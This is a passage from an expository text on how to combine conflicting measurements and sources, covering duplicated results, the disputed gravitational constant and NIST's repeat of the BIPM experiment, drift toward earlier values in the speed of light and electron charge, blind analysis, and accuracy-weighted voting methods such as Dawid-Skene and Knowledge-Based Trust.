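With ten documents, chi-squared is 70.8 and the Birge ratio is 2.80, so the analyst would notice that something was wrong. But even with the uncertainty enlarged to 0.34, the combined estimate is still 2.7 standard uncertainties from the true value, because widening the interval does not correct the shift in its centre caused by the copies.

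More copies make matters worse. With eighty instead of eight, the weighted mean would be 152.21. The Birge ratio would fall to 1.3, because seventy-two more identical results add to *n* − 1 much faster than to chi-squared, and the enlarged uncertainty would be only 0.07.

The robust average and the exclusion rule did best when applied to the three origins, but they do worst when applied to the ten documents. The robust average gives less weight to values far from the main group, and the copies have put the main group at 152.0. The exclusion rule first removes document 9, which has the highest stated precision and therefore lies the most uncertainties (5.1) from the mean, and then removes document 10. The eight remaining copies agree perfectly, and the true value lies eleven of their combined standard uncertainties away.

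Random-effects pooling is distorted more than the weighted mean because it makes the weights more equal, and weighting ten documents equally is close to counting them.

The formal remedy is a covariance matrix, a table that records how strongly the errors of each pair of results move together. If eight results all have a correlation of 1 with each other, together they count as one result. Results from laboratories that share only part of their equipment have a correlation between 0 and 1. To fill in the matrix, somebody still has to find out where each result came from.

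### Choosing a method

Statisticians compare such methods by their *coverage*, the proportion of simulated data sets in which a 95% interval contains the true value. Bodnar and Eriksson (2021), in *Bayesian model selection*, summarise a 2016 study of what happens when the analyst picks the wrong model. Each method worked well on data that fitted its own assumptions. When the simulated laboratories had all understated their uncertainties by a common factor, random-effects intervals still contained the true value about 95% of the time. When the laboratories had separate offsets, intervals based on Birge's scaling became unreliable. These results favour random effects when nothing is known about the errors.

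However, the simulated offsets were as likely to be positive as negative, so the study is less reassuring about errors that mostly go one way, such as those from impure samples.

Bodnar and Eriksson also ask whether they can tell from the data which model is right. They use a *Bayes factor*, the probability of the observed results under one model divided by their probability under the other, with each probability averaged over the possible values of that model's unknowns. Neither model has agreed starting probabilities for its unknowns, so they use two of the results to set these and the rest to compare the models, then repeat this for every possible pair of results.

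In 10,000 simulated data sets for each setting, the method usually identified the right model when there were ten or more results. With ten, it correctly identified random effects at least 80% of the time in most settings, and common scaling 70–80% of the time. With five uncorrelated results, it tended to select random effects whichever model had produced the data. Three melting points are therefore too few to show which model is right, and an analyst has to choose based on what is known about the chemistry and the laboratories.

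Mana and colleagues compare a wider set of hypotheses, in which the stated uncertainties are right, too small by a common factor, too small by a common added amount, or merely lower limits. A more flexible model can fit more data sets, but it spreads its probability over all of them, so it comes out ahead only if simpler models fit the observed results poorly. Their derivation also justifies Birge's old rule for the case where the uncertainties are all wrong by one unknown factor and every factor is equally plausible beforehand. The most probable value of that factor is then the Birge ratio.

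### The gravitational constant

The gravitational constant, *G*, is the most persistent real case of measurements that disagree. Henry Cavendish's 1798 experiment, designed to find the density of the Earth, implies a value of *G* within 0.34% of the modern one. Merkatas and colleagues point out that in the 220 years since, the worst error among good measurements has shrunk only about tenfold. *G* is hard to measure because gravity between laboratory-sized objects is extremely weak and experiments can't be shielded from the pull of their surroundings.

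Their sixteen results, published between 1982 and 2018, range from 6.67191 to 6.67559, many with uncertainties below 0.0002. The US institute JILA got 6.67260 ± 0.00025 and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) in France got 6.67554 ± 0.00016, a difference of ten standard uncertainties. Even two methods used by the same Chinese group in 2018 disagreed, giving *G* as 6.674184 and 6.674484, each ± 0.000078. Chi-squared for the whole set is 198, where 15 would be normal.

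CODATA recommends 6.67430 ± 0.00015. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, notes that the 2022 adjustment used the same sixteen results and expansion factor of 3.9 as the 2018 adjustment. The factor comes from the BIPM result, which lies 7.8 of its stated uncertainties from the mean.

Other methods applied to the same sixteen results give somewhat lower answers.

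| Method | *G* | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean with maximum-likelihood scaling | 6.67429 | 0.00013 |
| Weighted mean with a factor of 3.9 | 6.67429 | 0.00015 |
| Random effects (DerSimonian–Laird) | 6.67399 | 0.00025 |
| Random effects with heavier tails (a weighted median) | 6.67408 | 0.00030 |
| Several levels of dark uncertainty | 6.67408 | 0.00024 |

Scaling and random effects give different values for the same reason as in the melting-point example. The least precise experiments mostly gave low values, and adding a common variance increases their share of the weight. The most precise of the older results, from the University of Washington in 2000, has about 116 times the weight of the least precise one under scaling and only 4 times under random effects. Scaling also gives nearly half the total weight to the two 2018 results from the Chinese group. If the two methods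 shared an error that their stated uncertainties left out, much of that error would carry over into the recommended value.

The last row of the table shows the method that Merkatas and colleagues developed. Both standard approaches penalise every result alike, including those that agree well with the consensus. The new method instead assigns each result, with some probability, to one of several groups, each with its own amount of dark uncertainty. A value far from the rest will probably belong to a group with large dark uncertainty and lose weight, while one near the middle keeps most of its influence. This seems fairer to the good experiments, but it also means that a result gains weight by landing near the consensus.

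The evidence for one method over another is slight. Bodnar and Eriksson found that the median Bayes factor for *G* favoured Birge's scaling over random effects by only about 2.4 to 1, although random effects did better for only 13 of the 120 possible pairs of starting results. Kumar compared scaling with three alternatives, using a criterion that penalises extra parameters. Scaling came first with a relative weight of 0.58, against 0.10 for a common added variance. Neither comparison identifies a physical cause, and the answers in the table all overlap.

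More experiments would reduce the Birge ratio slowly. Merkatas and colleagues cite an estimate that thirteen more measurements, which would take perhaps thirty years, would lower it by a factor of only 1.4 even if they were all close to the present average. That reduction would come from the larger *n* − 1, as it does with the eighty copies, and the existing discrepancies would remain unexplained.

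### NIST repeats the BIPM measurement

One group tried to explain a discrepancy rather than add another independent measurement. In 2016, the BIPM shipped its apparatus to NIST in Maryland, where Stephan Schlamminger and colleagues spent a decade repeating its experiment. Four metal cylinders on a rotating carousel attract four smaller ones on a disk, which hangs from a thin copper-beryllium strip. The team measured the attraction in two ways, from how far the strip twisted and from the voltage needed to stop it twisting. A colleague had hidden an offset in the masses, so the researchers did not know their result until they had finished the main analysis.

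The published result is 6.67387, which NIST announced when the paper appeared in the journal *Metrologia* in April 2026. Refractor's *10-year experiment reveals why gravity is so hard to measure* gives the standard uncertainty as 0.00038. The abstract on NIST's web page for the paper, Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues' *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (2026), gives a different figure, 6.67366 ± 0.00020. That abstract is probably from an earlier draft. Its author list lacks Antonio Possolo, who is listed on the published paper, and its stated relative uncertainty is a tenth of what its own numbers imply. Anyone who collected both pages would have two conflicting reports of a single measurement and should not average them.

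The published value is about 0.025% below the BIPM's corrected result (NIST's announcement gives 0.0235%), a gap of four times their combined standard uncertainty. It is only about one combined uncertainty below CODATA's recommended value. So the same apparatus, in another laboratory and with some new parts, did not reproduce the high BIPM value.

The NIST team found one previously unknown effect. Traces of gas left in the vacuum chamber, together with tiny temperature differences, twist the strip slightly. Schlamminger said in The Debrief's *Sealed in an Envelope for a Decade* that the BIPM's stated uncertainty did not include this effect. He thought the effect was unlikely to explain the whole difference, but too little is known about the temperatures and pressures in the French laboratory to check.

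Results within the new experiment also disagree. In its announcement, NIST described the results with copper and sapphire masses as "virtually identical", but the four values Kumar takes from the published paper are further apart than that suggests.

| Masses and method | *G* | Relative uncertainty (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Copper, voltage | 6.673642 | 23.2 |
| Copper, twist | 6.674021 | 30.3 |
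| Sapphire, voltage | 6.672637 | 37.5 |
| Sapphire, twist | 6.673636 | 93.9 |

The two voltage results differ by 150 parts per million. After allowing for the errors that the four values share, Kumar calculates a chi-squared of 25, where 3 would be normal, and a Birge ratio of 2.89. The NIST team combined the values with a model that gives each one its own offset. The resulting uncertainty, 57 parts per million, is larger than the uncertainties of three of the four values. An ordinary weighted mean would have greatly overstated the experiment's precision.

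Kumar also tests whether the new NIST values fit the earlier record. He leaves the BIPM's result out of that record because the NIST and BIPM experiments share apparatus. The remaining fifteen results still have a Birge ratio of 3.07. With their stated uncertainties, the four NIST values disagree strongly with the earlier mean. If those uncertainties are multiplied by about three, the same factor the earlier experiments need, the disagreement is unremarkable, and the probability of one at least that large is 0.38. Kumar prefers this second test, which assumes that NIST's uncertainties are too small by about the same factor as the earlier ones. The scatter among the four NIST values supports that assumption but does not prove it.

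If CODATA simply added a result with an uncertainty of 0.00038 to the other sixteen, the new result would get about 1% of the weight under Birge's scaling and about 6% under random effects. Either way, a result that took ten years of work would hardly change the recommended value. It is mainly useful as evidence about the BIPM's result, which currently determines CODATA's expansion factor.

### Errors that most results share

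Every test described so far uses differences between results. If all the results are wrong by the same amount, so is the mean. Each result's distance from the mean stays the same, so chi-squared and the Birge ratio don't change.

Suppose both modern laboratories had bought the compound from the same supplier, and an impurity lowered their readings by 1 °C, to 153.1 and 152.9. Their weighted mean would be 153.04 ± 0.17, with the same Birge ratio as before, 0.55. With the handbook included, the mean would be 152.93 ± 0.16. Chi-squared would be 4.2 instead of 15.3, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about one time in eight. The three results would therefore pass the usual test for consistency, even though their mean would be almost seven standard uncertainties from the truth. Adding results from a hundred more laboratories that used the same supplier would shrink the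 stated uncertainty without reducing the error.

Carefully compiled constants have combined the best results available, and errors that nobody knew about have still remained in the average. Grégis plots the recommended values of the Planck constant, a basic quantity in quantum physics, since 1941. The values converge over the decades, but several times a new value fell well outside the range that the previous one allowed, for instance between 1950 and 1952.

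The gravity experiments may contain an example. The twist method gave a higher value than the voltage method in both versions of the BIPM apparatus and again at NIST, although the earliest difference was small enough to be chance. In the NIST data, Kumar finds that a constant unwanted torque of about 1.9 trillionths of a newton-metre would explain the differences better than an error proportional to the signal. He can't tell which of the two methods it affects. Averaging their results would halve such an error at best, and repeating both methods in the same apparatus would reproduce it.

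Changing the conditions can expose such an error. Kumar proposes moving the masses to vary the gravitational pull. A fixed unwanted torque would then distort *G* more when the pull was weak, while a proportional error would distort it equally at every strength. Similarly, a chemist could purify the sample again and remeasure its melting point. If the melting point rose, the earlier values were too low, however closely they had agreed.

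## When new results drift toward earlier values

Two laboratories can make the same error without sharing a supplier or an instrument, because the second usually knows what the first one found. Bokulich and Bocchi, in *Kuhn’s ‘5th Law of Thermodynamics’*, describe how the results of one period can gather around a value that later turns out to be wrong. Physicists call this the *bandwagon effect*, and *drift toward earlier values* is a plainer name for it. It makes independent origins hard to count. A reader who traces the citations will find a separate experiment behind every number, because each laboratory did make its own measurement, but the numbers still depend on each other.

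### How separate experiments produce dependent numbers

Birge published the standard explanation for this drift in 1957, after hearing it from Ernest Lawrence, a Nobel-winning experimenter at Berkeley. A new precision apparatus has many faults, and its early results are far from the accepted value. The experimenter finds and corrects faults until a result comes out close to that value, then stops looking for more.

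Suppose a chemist's thermometer reads 2 °C too low and a second fault adds 3 °C to her measurements. For a compound that melts at 154.0 °C, she gets 155.0 °C. The handbook says 152.0 °C, so she looks for a mistake, finds the second fault, and corrects her result to 152.0 °C. That matches the handbook, so she stops looking and misses the thermometer's fault. If she had found that fault first, she would have got 157.0 °C and kept looking. The correction she made was valid, and the bias came only from her decision to stop there.

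Checking surprising results carefully is sensible because they are often wrong. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) describes a 1996 measurement of the gravitational constant by PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, that differed from the accepted value by 50 standard uncertainties. PTB took eight years to trace the problem to a false assumption about one component. The harm comes from checking unsurprising results less carefully.

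Results can also cluster when laboratories take an auxiliary constant, such as the viscosity of air, from the same table. If that constant is wrong, their results will be wrong in the same direction even if none of them knows the others' answers.

Withholding outliers has a similar effect. Bailey mentions a comparison between metrology laboratories in which the results for one quantity were not published because some laboratories had reported "incorrect results". A reader of the published record would see better agreement than the laboratories achieved.

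### A simulation without noise

Suppose the melting point is 154.0 °C and the first report, the 1931 handbook, gives 152.0. Five laboratories then measure the compound in turn. Each gets exactly 154.0 but publishes a weighted average of 70% the last published value and 30% its own measurement. The 70% represents the combined effect of all those decisions about when to stop checking, since no real laboratory would mix the numbers deliberately.

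The second report is 0.7 × 152.0 + 0.3 × 154.0, or 152.60. The full series is 152.00, 152.60, 153.02, 153.31, 153.52 and 153.66, and the *n*th report is

154.0 − 2.0 × 0.7ⁿ⁻¹

The mean of the six values is 153.02. If the laboratories had published their own measurements, the mean would have been 153.67 and the median exactly 154.0. The handbook should have one sixth of the weight in the mean, but it has 49% because each report includes part of the previous value. The latest report is still 0.34 too low, and the error doesn't fall below 0.1 until the tenth.

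The usual consistency test would not detect the problem. If each report stated an uncertainty of 0.5, chi-squared would be 7.9. About 5 would be expected if the reports were consistent, and chance alone would produce 7.9 or more about one time in six. The combined result would be 153.02 ± 0.20, almost five standard uncertainties from the true value.

But chi-squared ignores the order of the results, which is informative here. Six independent measurements of one quantity would rise or fall steadily from first to last only once in 360 times. Noise in real measurements would blur the trend, but drift also reduces that noise. If each laboratory's own measurement had a random error of 0.5, the differences between successive reports would eventually have a standard deviation of about 0.16, compared with 0.71 for independent results.

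Anyone who knew the 70% figure could undo the drift by subtracting 70% of the previous report from each new one and dividing the result by 0.3. In practice nobody knows it, and it probably varies between laboratories.

### The speed of light

The best-documented case is the speed of light. Isaac's *Escape from Zanzibar* (2022) collects the measurements from 1935 to 1950 but does not discuss differences in how their uncertainties were calculated. The table adds the value Birge recommended in 1929, which Bokulich and Bocchi report. The last column compares each value with today's, 299,792.458 km/s. According to Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, that value became exact by definition in 1983, based on a 1972 measurement with an uncertainty of about one metre per second.

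| Year | Result | Speed of light (km/s) | Difference from today's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | Birge's recommended value | 299,796 ± 4 | +3.5 |
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 ± 6 | −18.5 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 ± 15 | −21.5 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 ± 10 | −21.5 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 ± 14 | −16.5 |
| 1941 | Birge's recommended value | 299,776 ± 4 | −16.5 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 ± 9 | +0.5 |
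| 1949 | Bergstrand | 299,796 ± 2 | +3.5 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | −0.1 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 | +0.2 |

The 1935–41 measurements of the speed of light converged about 17 km/s below today's value. Drift toward earlier values can't explain the 1935 result, which was 22 km/s below the recommended value of the time. It came from almost 3,000 readings with a rotating mirror in California, and its reported precision was higher than that of any earlier measurement. The question is why the next three results were so close to it.

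The four measurements of 1935–41 agree suspiciously well. Their Birge ratio is 0.21, and chance would produce one that low only about 1% of the time. In 1957, Birge looked back at the eight results behind his 1941 value, which six investigators had obtained using four methods. The results agreed about twice as well as their uncertainties implied.

Some of this agreement came later, though, when Birge suggested a correction for the effect of air on light. The table includes that correction, but Anderson originally published 299,764 in 1937, and Hüttel published 299,768. With the original figures, the Birge ratio is 0.46. Chance would produce a ratio that low or lower about one time in nine. So neither man could have stopped checking because he saw the close match in the table, although both published figures were within one uncertainty of the 1935 value.

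A shared instrument could also explain the clustering. Anderson and Hüttel both used a Kerr cell, an electrically controlled device for modulating light, and compared beams that had travelled different distances. But Bergstrand also used a Kerr cell, over several kilometres, and got the higher values. So the method doesn't always give a low answer, although a fixed timing error would matter less over Bergstrand's longer path. Expectation is the more likely cause, but it can't be proved from the published numbers.

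Birge may have contributed to the drift. He had suggested 299,776 ± 4 in 1934, partly from preliminary data from the California experiment, and his 1941 average was exactly the same. He also assigned the 1935 result its uncertainty of 6 by treating the readings in a sharp central peak as good and the widely scattered ones as bad. The standard deviation of all the readings is 13.3, which would put today's value only about 1.4 standard deviations away.

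The correction came partly from people who were trying to locate aircraft. During the Second World War, the British radar system Oboe calculated distances from the travel time of radio signals. Its engineers found systematic errors, which largely disappeared when they replaced the official speed of light with 299,787.6 km/s. Carl Aslakson, who was adapting the American system Shoran for surveying, found that its distances disagreed with ground surveys. He first looked for faults in the equipment and calculations, and only as a last resort calculated what speed would remove the disagreement.

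Mary Jane Camplair of the US Army Map Service had independently compared Shoran distances with map distances, and her correction implied a speed of light of 299,792.3 km/s. The discrepancy grew with distance, as it would if the assumed speed were wrong. A fixed delay in the electronics would have shifted every distance equally. Birge's value would make a 300 km distance measure about 16 metres too short.

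In 1878 the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the speed of light as an example of how different methods converge on a "destined centre" as they improve. Peebles (2024) quotes the passage approvingly in *The Physicists' Philosophy of Physics*, and Peirce was right in the long run. But in 1941 several methods agreed on the wrong value, so agreement between methods is weaker evidence when the experimenters know which answer to expect.

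### Millikan and the electron

Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge by watching charged oil drops move through air, and his answer was slightly too low. In the physicist Richard Feynman's account, each later result was a little higher than the last, until the values settled at the right number. Feynman said experimenters had looked harder for reasons to reject a result far above Millikan's than one close to it.

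SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) checks this story against published values. The table lists the main experimental values, in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. The modern value is 1.6022.

| Year | Experimenter | Method | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | Oil drops | 1.5920 ± 0.0030 |
| 1917 | Millikan | Oil drops | 1.5920 ± 0.0032 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-rays | 1.5924 ± 0.0023 |
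| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.5988 ± 0.0048 |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6031 ± 0.0010 |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6023 ± 0.0002 |
| 1936 | Kellström | Oil drops | 1.6071 ± 0.0037 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drops | 1.5850 ± 0.0027 |

Feynman was right that Millikan used the wrong viscosity for air and that Millikan's value was too low. Henrion and Fischhoff (2002, first published 1986) put the error at 0.6%, or three standard deviations, in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*. Nobody suspected the error for about 15 years, according to a 1957 book by Cohen, Crowe and DuMond that Bokulich and Bocchi quote.

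However, the published values jump between 1928 and 1931, when physicists began to use X-rays, instead of showing the slow climb. Bearden's 1931 result is already slightly above the modern value. The only step in between is Bäcklin's 1929 result, and its uncertainty range includes the modern value. The list contains only papers that its compiler could obtain, so some steps may be missing, but there may never have been many. APS Physics quotes Gerald Holton as saying that other experiments did not improve on Millikan's result until a decade later.

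Wadlund's result fits Feynman's explanation best. Using a completely different method, Wadlund got 4.774 in the units of the time, the same four digits as Millikan. Wadlund may have stopped checking when the numbers matched, or the match may have been a coincidence, and one result is not enough to tell which.

Millikan also left some drops out of his calculation, and critics later accused him of selecting the data that agreed. Ashworth says in *Robert Millikan* that historians have largely vindicated him, because those measurements were uncertain. Either way, the wrong viscosity affected both the drops he kept and the ones he left out. It also affected other constants that physicists calculated from the electron's charge. Millikan's error is therefore better evidence for the danger of a shared constant than for the gradual drift that Feynman described.

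### How often stated uncertainties are too small

When new results drift toward earlier values, they agree too closely for a while. A new method can then change the accepted value, leaving all of those results far from it at once. Both effects should be visible in large collections of measurements.

Henrion and Fischhoff compared historical values of physical constants with the best modern ones and found that physicists had often stated uncertainties that were too small. According to CCSP's *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft review for the US government, their graph of the speed of light shows about 25 years in which the recommended range excluded the modern value. That period seems too long, since Birge's 1929 range just includes the modern value, but his 1941 range misses it by a wide margin. The review reports similar results for Planck's constant, Avogadro's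 number, and the electron's charge and mass.

Laboratory studies of judgement show how large this overconfidence can be. In the studies the review summarises, people gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time but missed it between 5% and 50% of the time. Physicists have more information than volunteers guessing at distances, but they also have to estimate errors they haven't discovered.

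Bailey's sample is much larger, with about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He paired the measurements of each quantity and divided the difference between the two values in each pair by their combined uncertainty. The table shows how often the result was above 2 and above 5.

| Field | Measurements | Quantities | Above 2 | Above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5,580 | 310 | 18% | 2.0% |
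| Particle physics | 8,469 | 864 | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 12,380 | 1,437 | 16% | 3.3% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 14,097 | 617 | 35% | 12% |
| Physical constants | 320 | 7 | 22% | 7.8% |
| Expected from a bell curve | – | – | 4.6% | 0.00006% |

Disagreements of more than five combined uncertainties should almost never happen, yet they occur in 2% to 12% of the comparisons. Leaving out results from before 2000 makes little difference in most fields, so old data are not the reason. Important quantities, such as physical constants, are affected too.

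Bailey also found signs of drift. In particle physics, nuclear physics and the physical constants, two results were more likely to agree if they were published around the same time. The medical data did not show this pattern. Apart from the extreme cases, the physics results also scattered 10% to 30% less than their stated uncertainties implied. Either drift or overcautious uncertainties could cause that, and Bailey leaves both possibilities open.

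In the comparisons between laboratories, the participants measured the same thing at about the same time without knowing the expected answer or each other's results. Large disagreements were most common in these comparisons, as one would expect if knowing the answer suppresses disagreement elsewhere. But the comparisons range from contaminated food to mass standards, so the difficulty of the measurements may also explain the difference. When Bailey looked only at six leading national laboratories measuring physical standards, large disagreements were much rarer.

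### Telling expectation from a shared cause

Close agreement can also mean that the measurements are good. It becomes suspicious when results agree more closely than expected from their stated uncertainties, especially since laboratories usually disagree more than expected. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, wrote that the difference between two laboratories was almost always a large multiple of their estimated errors.

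If experimenters are guided by the accepted value, their results should shift when it changes, and results published further apart in time should agree less. Bailey's data on publication dates fit this, but they don't rule out a shared cause, because laboratories working in the same decade also tend to use similar methods and the same tables of constants.

If the papers record which value of a constant they used, an analyst can test directly whether a wrong value caused the agreement by recalculating each result with the corrected one. If all the results move to the new value, the constant was the cause, and if they remain clustered around the old one, the clustering has another cause. The recalculation requires the original readings or a full account of the calculation, so a table of final values isn't enough.

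A jump in the reported value when a new method arrives fits both explanations, as the electron's charge and the speed of light show. Sometimes nobody finds the cause. Henrion and Fischhoff describe six measurements, made before 1973, of a number that expresses a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter. The six agreed reasonably well, but more accurate later measurements differed from the average of the six by about seven standard deviations, and nothing in the experimental procedures explained why.

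### Blinding

In a *blind analysis*, someone else shifts the data by a secret amount, and the experimenter finishes looking for faults before learning the amount. This prevents her from stopping the search when she reaches the expected answer, because she can't tell when she has reached it.

Suppose a colleague secretly adds 3.3 °C to all the chemist's readings. She first sees 158.3, and after correcting one fault she sees 155.3. She can't tell from either number whether she is close to the handbook's 152.0, so she has no reason to stop before she has checked the thermometer too. The NIST team that repeated the French measurement of gravity protected itself in a similar way.

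Isaac describes a more elaborate version at Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory, where researchers measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. An outsider slightly changed the rate of the clock that timed the data. Six groups then analysed the data separately, each with its own further hidden shift. They removed these shifts only after every group had finished. The change to the clock stayed secret until the groups had compared results and decided to publish.

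Agreeing in advance to publish whatever the result is also prevents the team from withholding it because it looks wrong. Isaac argues that blinding turns the experimenters' bias into random noise, because the direction in which they might be tempted to correct is no longer related to the accepted value.

Blinding does not correct a wrong constant or an impure sample. If Millikan had worked blind with the same value for the viscosity of air, he would have got the same wrong charge. Blinding also protects only the experiments that use it, so the results of a later team that works without it can still drift toward an earlier blind result.

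It is useful for someone weighing documents to record whether an analysis was blind, along with the method, the measurement date and the constants used. Agreement between two blind results is stronger evidence than the same agreement between results from researchers who knew what to expect.

### Why the date alone is not enough

It isn't safe for a model to simply trust the latest result, although the newest report is always the best in the simulation. Birge's 1941 value for the speed of light was almost five times as far from the truth as his 1929 value, and Bäcklin and Flemberg's 1936 oil-drop result was further off than Millikan's 1913 result. The newest document may also repeat an old measurement, since a website can copy the 1931 handbook today.

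Trusting the oldest result would be worse in the simulation and no safer in practice, although some proposals for training models favour old sources. Beauchemin and Staley report that Marie Alfred Cornu measured the speed of light in 1876 as 300,400 ± 300 km/s, about 600 km/s too high. Bokulich and Bocchi note that five results from before 1907 agreed well with one another but averaged 299,873 km/s, about 80 km/s too high.

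Precision isn't a sufficient guide either. Isaac argues that precision is what eventually breaks a bandwagon, as Bergstrand's 1950 measurement did with its uncertainty of 0.25. But the 1935 measurement attracted followers partly because it also claimed unusual precision.

The Particle Data Group gives more specific reasons for preferring new data. It discards older results when newer ones have smaller systematic errors, more checks on those errors, corrections unknown at the time of the older experiments, or much smaller errors overall, according to a passage quoted in aleph.se's *Scientific progress goes zig-zag*. It also says that most of its historical graphs show "a dull progression toward greater precision", so large jumps are unusual.

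The two modern papers put the melting point about two degrees above the handbook's value of 152.0, so drift toward the handbook can't explain the disagreement. If the handbook influenced the chemists at all, their results would be too low. Drift could still explain why the modern papers agree with each other, if the later chemists had read the earlier paper. That agreement would then be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements, but the earlier paper would still be evidence against the handbook.

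## Estimating reliability and checking claims from outside

Grouping the ten documents by origin leaves one handbook against two laboratories. A plain count treats the three as equals, while the metrologists' weights depend on uncertainties that the laboratories reported themselves and often understated. Many claims, such as whether a regulator approved a drug, come with no stated uncertainty. Another approach is to weight each source by how often it is right. The correct weight is easy to derive once that frequency is known, but the frequency is much harder to estimate when nobody has the answers.

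### How much one source should count

Take a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand, and a source that is right with probability *p*. If the true answer is yes, the source gives yes with probability *p*. If the true answer is no, it gives yes with probability 1 − *p*. A yes from this source therefore multiplies the odds of yes by *p*/(1 − *p*), and a no divides them by the same amount. The factors from independent sources multiply, so their logarithms add. The weight of a source is

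*w* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

and the best guess is the answer with the larger total weight. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors, provided the sources are independent and their accuracies known.

| Accuracy | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 1.39 | 2.94 | 4.60 |

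A source that is right half the time has no weight, and one that is usually wrong is evidence against whatever it supports. A source that is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, so it outweighs seven 60% sources that all disagree with it (2.84 combined), but not eight (3.24). It has a 53% chance of being right against seven and a 43% chance against eight.

Eight such sources are less reliable than the expert. They outweigh the expert only when they all agree, and independent sources that are each right 60% of the time usually split. It takes about 65 of them for their majority to be right 95% of the time.

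The weight also depends on how many wrong answers are available. With *m* equally likely wrong answers, it becomes ln(*pm*/(1 − *p*)). If there are ten, a 60% source has a weight of 2.71 and a 95% source has a weight of 5.25, so just two 60% sources that agree outweigh the 95% source. The extra weight reflects how rarely independent sources make the same mistake, so it shouldn't be given to sources that copy each other.

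In practice, *p* is estimated from a track record, and a short record can give an extreme estimate. A source that got three out of three test questions right has an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight, so it would outweigh any number of others. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse the simpler weight *p* − ½, which is always finite but too low for excellent sources. With this weight, a 95% source outweighs only four 60% sources. A compromise is to treat every accuracy as equally plausible beforehand, which gives a source that was right on *k* of *n* test questions a weight of ln((*k* + 1)/(*n* − *k* + 1)). For three out of three this is 1.39, the weight of a source known to be 80% accurate.

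### Estimating accuracy without the answers

Medical records contain many judgements that nobody can check against a definitive answer. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without such an answer, using the pattern of agreement between observers. Their procedure is still widely used. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) describes a form of it with four steps.

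1. Choose a provisional answer to every question, usually the majority's.
2. Compare each source with the provisional answers to estimate its error rates. The procedure keeps a separate rate for each true answer, because a doctor may rarely miss a disease but often diagnose it in healthy people.
3. Use these rates, and how common each answer is overall, to calculate the probability of every possible answer to every question.
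4. Go back to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the provisional answers. If an answer has a probability of 0.6, a source that gave it gets six tenths of a point. Stop when the numbers no longer change.

Suppose sources A, B and C answer a very large number of yes-or-no questions independently, and are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time. The procedure has only their answers. To keep the example simple, each source has the same error rate whether the true answer is yes or no.

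| Stage | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Accuracy of C | Chance that A is right when B and C disagree with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the majority vote | 88% | 86% | 70% | 34% |
| One round later | 86% | 84% | 63% | 42% |
| At the end | 90% | 80% | 60% | 60% |

The procedure's estimates favor B and C over A at first, but favor A after many rounds. Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure".

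It may seem impossible to get accuracies out of answers alone, but three agreement rates are enough. Two independent sources with accuracies *p* and *q* agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1)

A and B agree on 74% of the questions, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. The left-hand side, which is twice the agreement rate minus 1, is therefore 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12 for the three pairs. Multiplying the two figures that involve A and dividing by the third gives (2*p* − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16/0.12 = 0.64, so A's accuracy is 90% if we assume that the sources are mostly right. Without that assumption, it could also be 10%, because three sources that were right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time would agree exactly as often.

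*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, which describes a software package for such models, reports that with real data the procedure often estimates error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in the 1979 paper. Such estimates are rarely believable, and they lead to infinite weights.

In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) used a simplified version of the method to combine nine small language models' answers to 1,560 questions in mathematics, science, law and common sense. Each model had up to 3 billion parameters. The combination got 76.9% right, 2.0 percentage points more than the best single model (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 3.6). Weights calculated from the correct answers did not do significantly better than weights estimated from agreement alone, which is good evidence that the method can work without an answer key. However, the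 method assumes that the models' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, and Rozza and colleagues chose models of different families, sizes and specialities so that they would fail on different questions.

### Scoring the web

Computer scientists call the same task *truth discovery* when the sources are websites or databases. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) describes a major family of methods that calculate trust in each source from belief in its claims, then belief in each claim from trust in the sources that make it, and repeat both steps.

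*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google, 2015) applied this loop to 2.8 billion statements that software had extracted from more than two billion web pages. Each statement had three parts, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA", the last of which is the value. In the basic version, the loop first assumes that every source is right 80% of the time. It then calculates the probability that each value is correct, and resets its estimate of each source's accuracy to the average probability of the values that source gave.

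The team found that the extraction software made far more errors than the web pages did. In their illustration, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Five extraction programs of mixed quality produce 12 readings of "USA" and 12 of "Kenya" from these eight pages. Counting the readings would produce a tie and attribute the software's errors to accurate pages. The team therefore estimated the accuracy of the programs and the pages separately.

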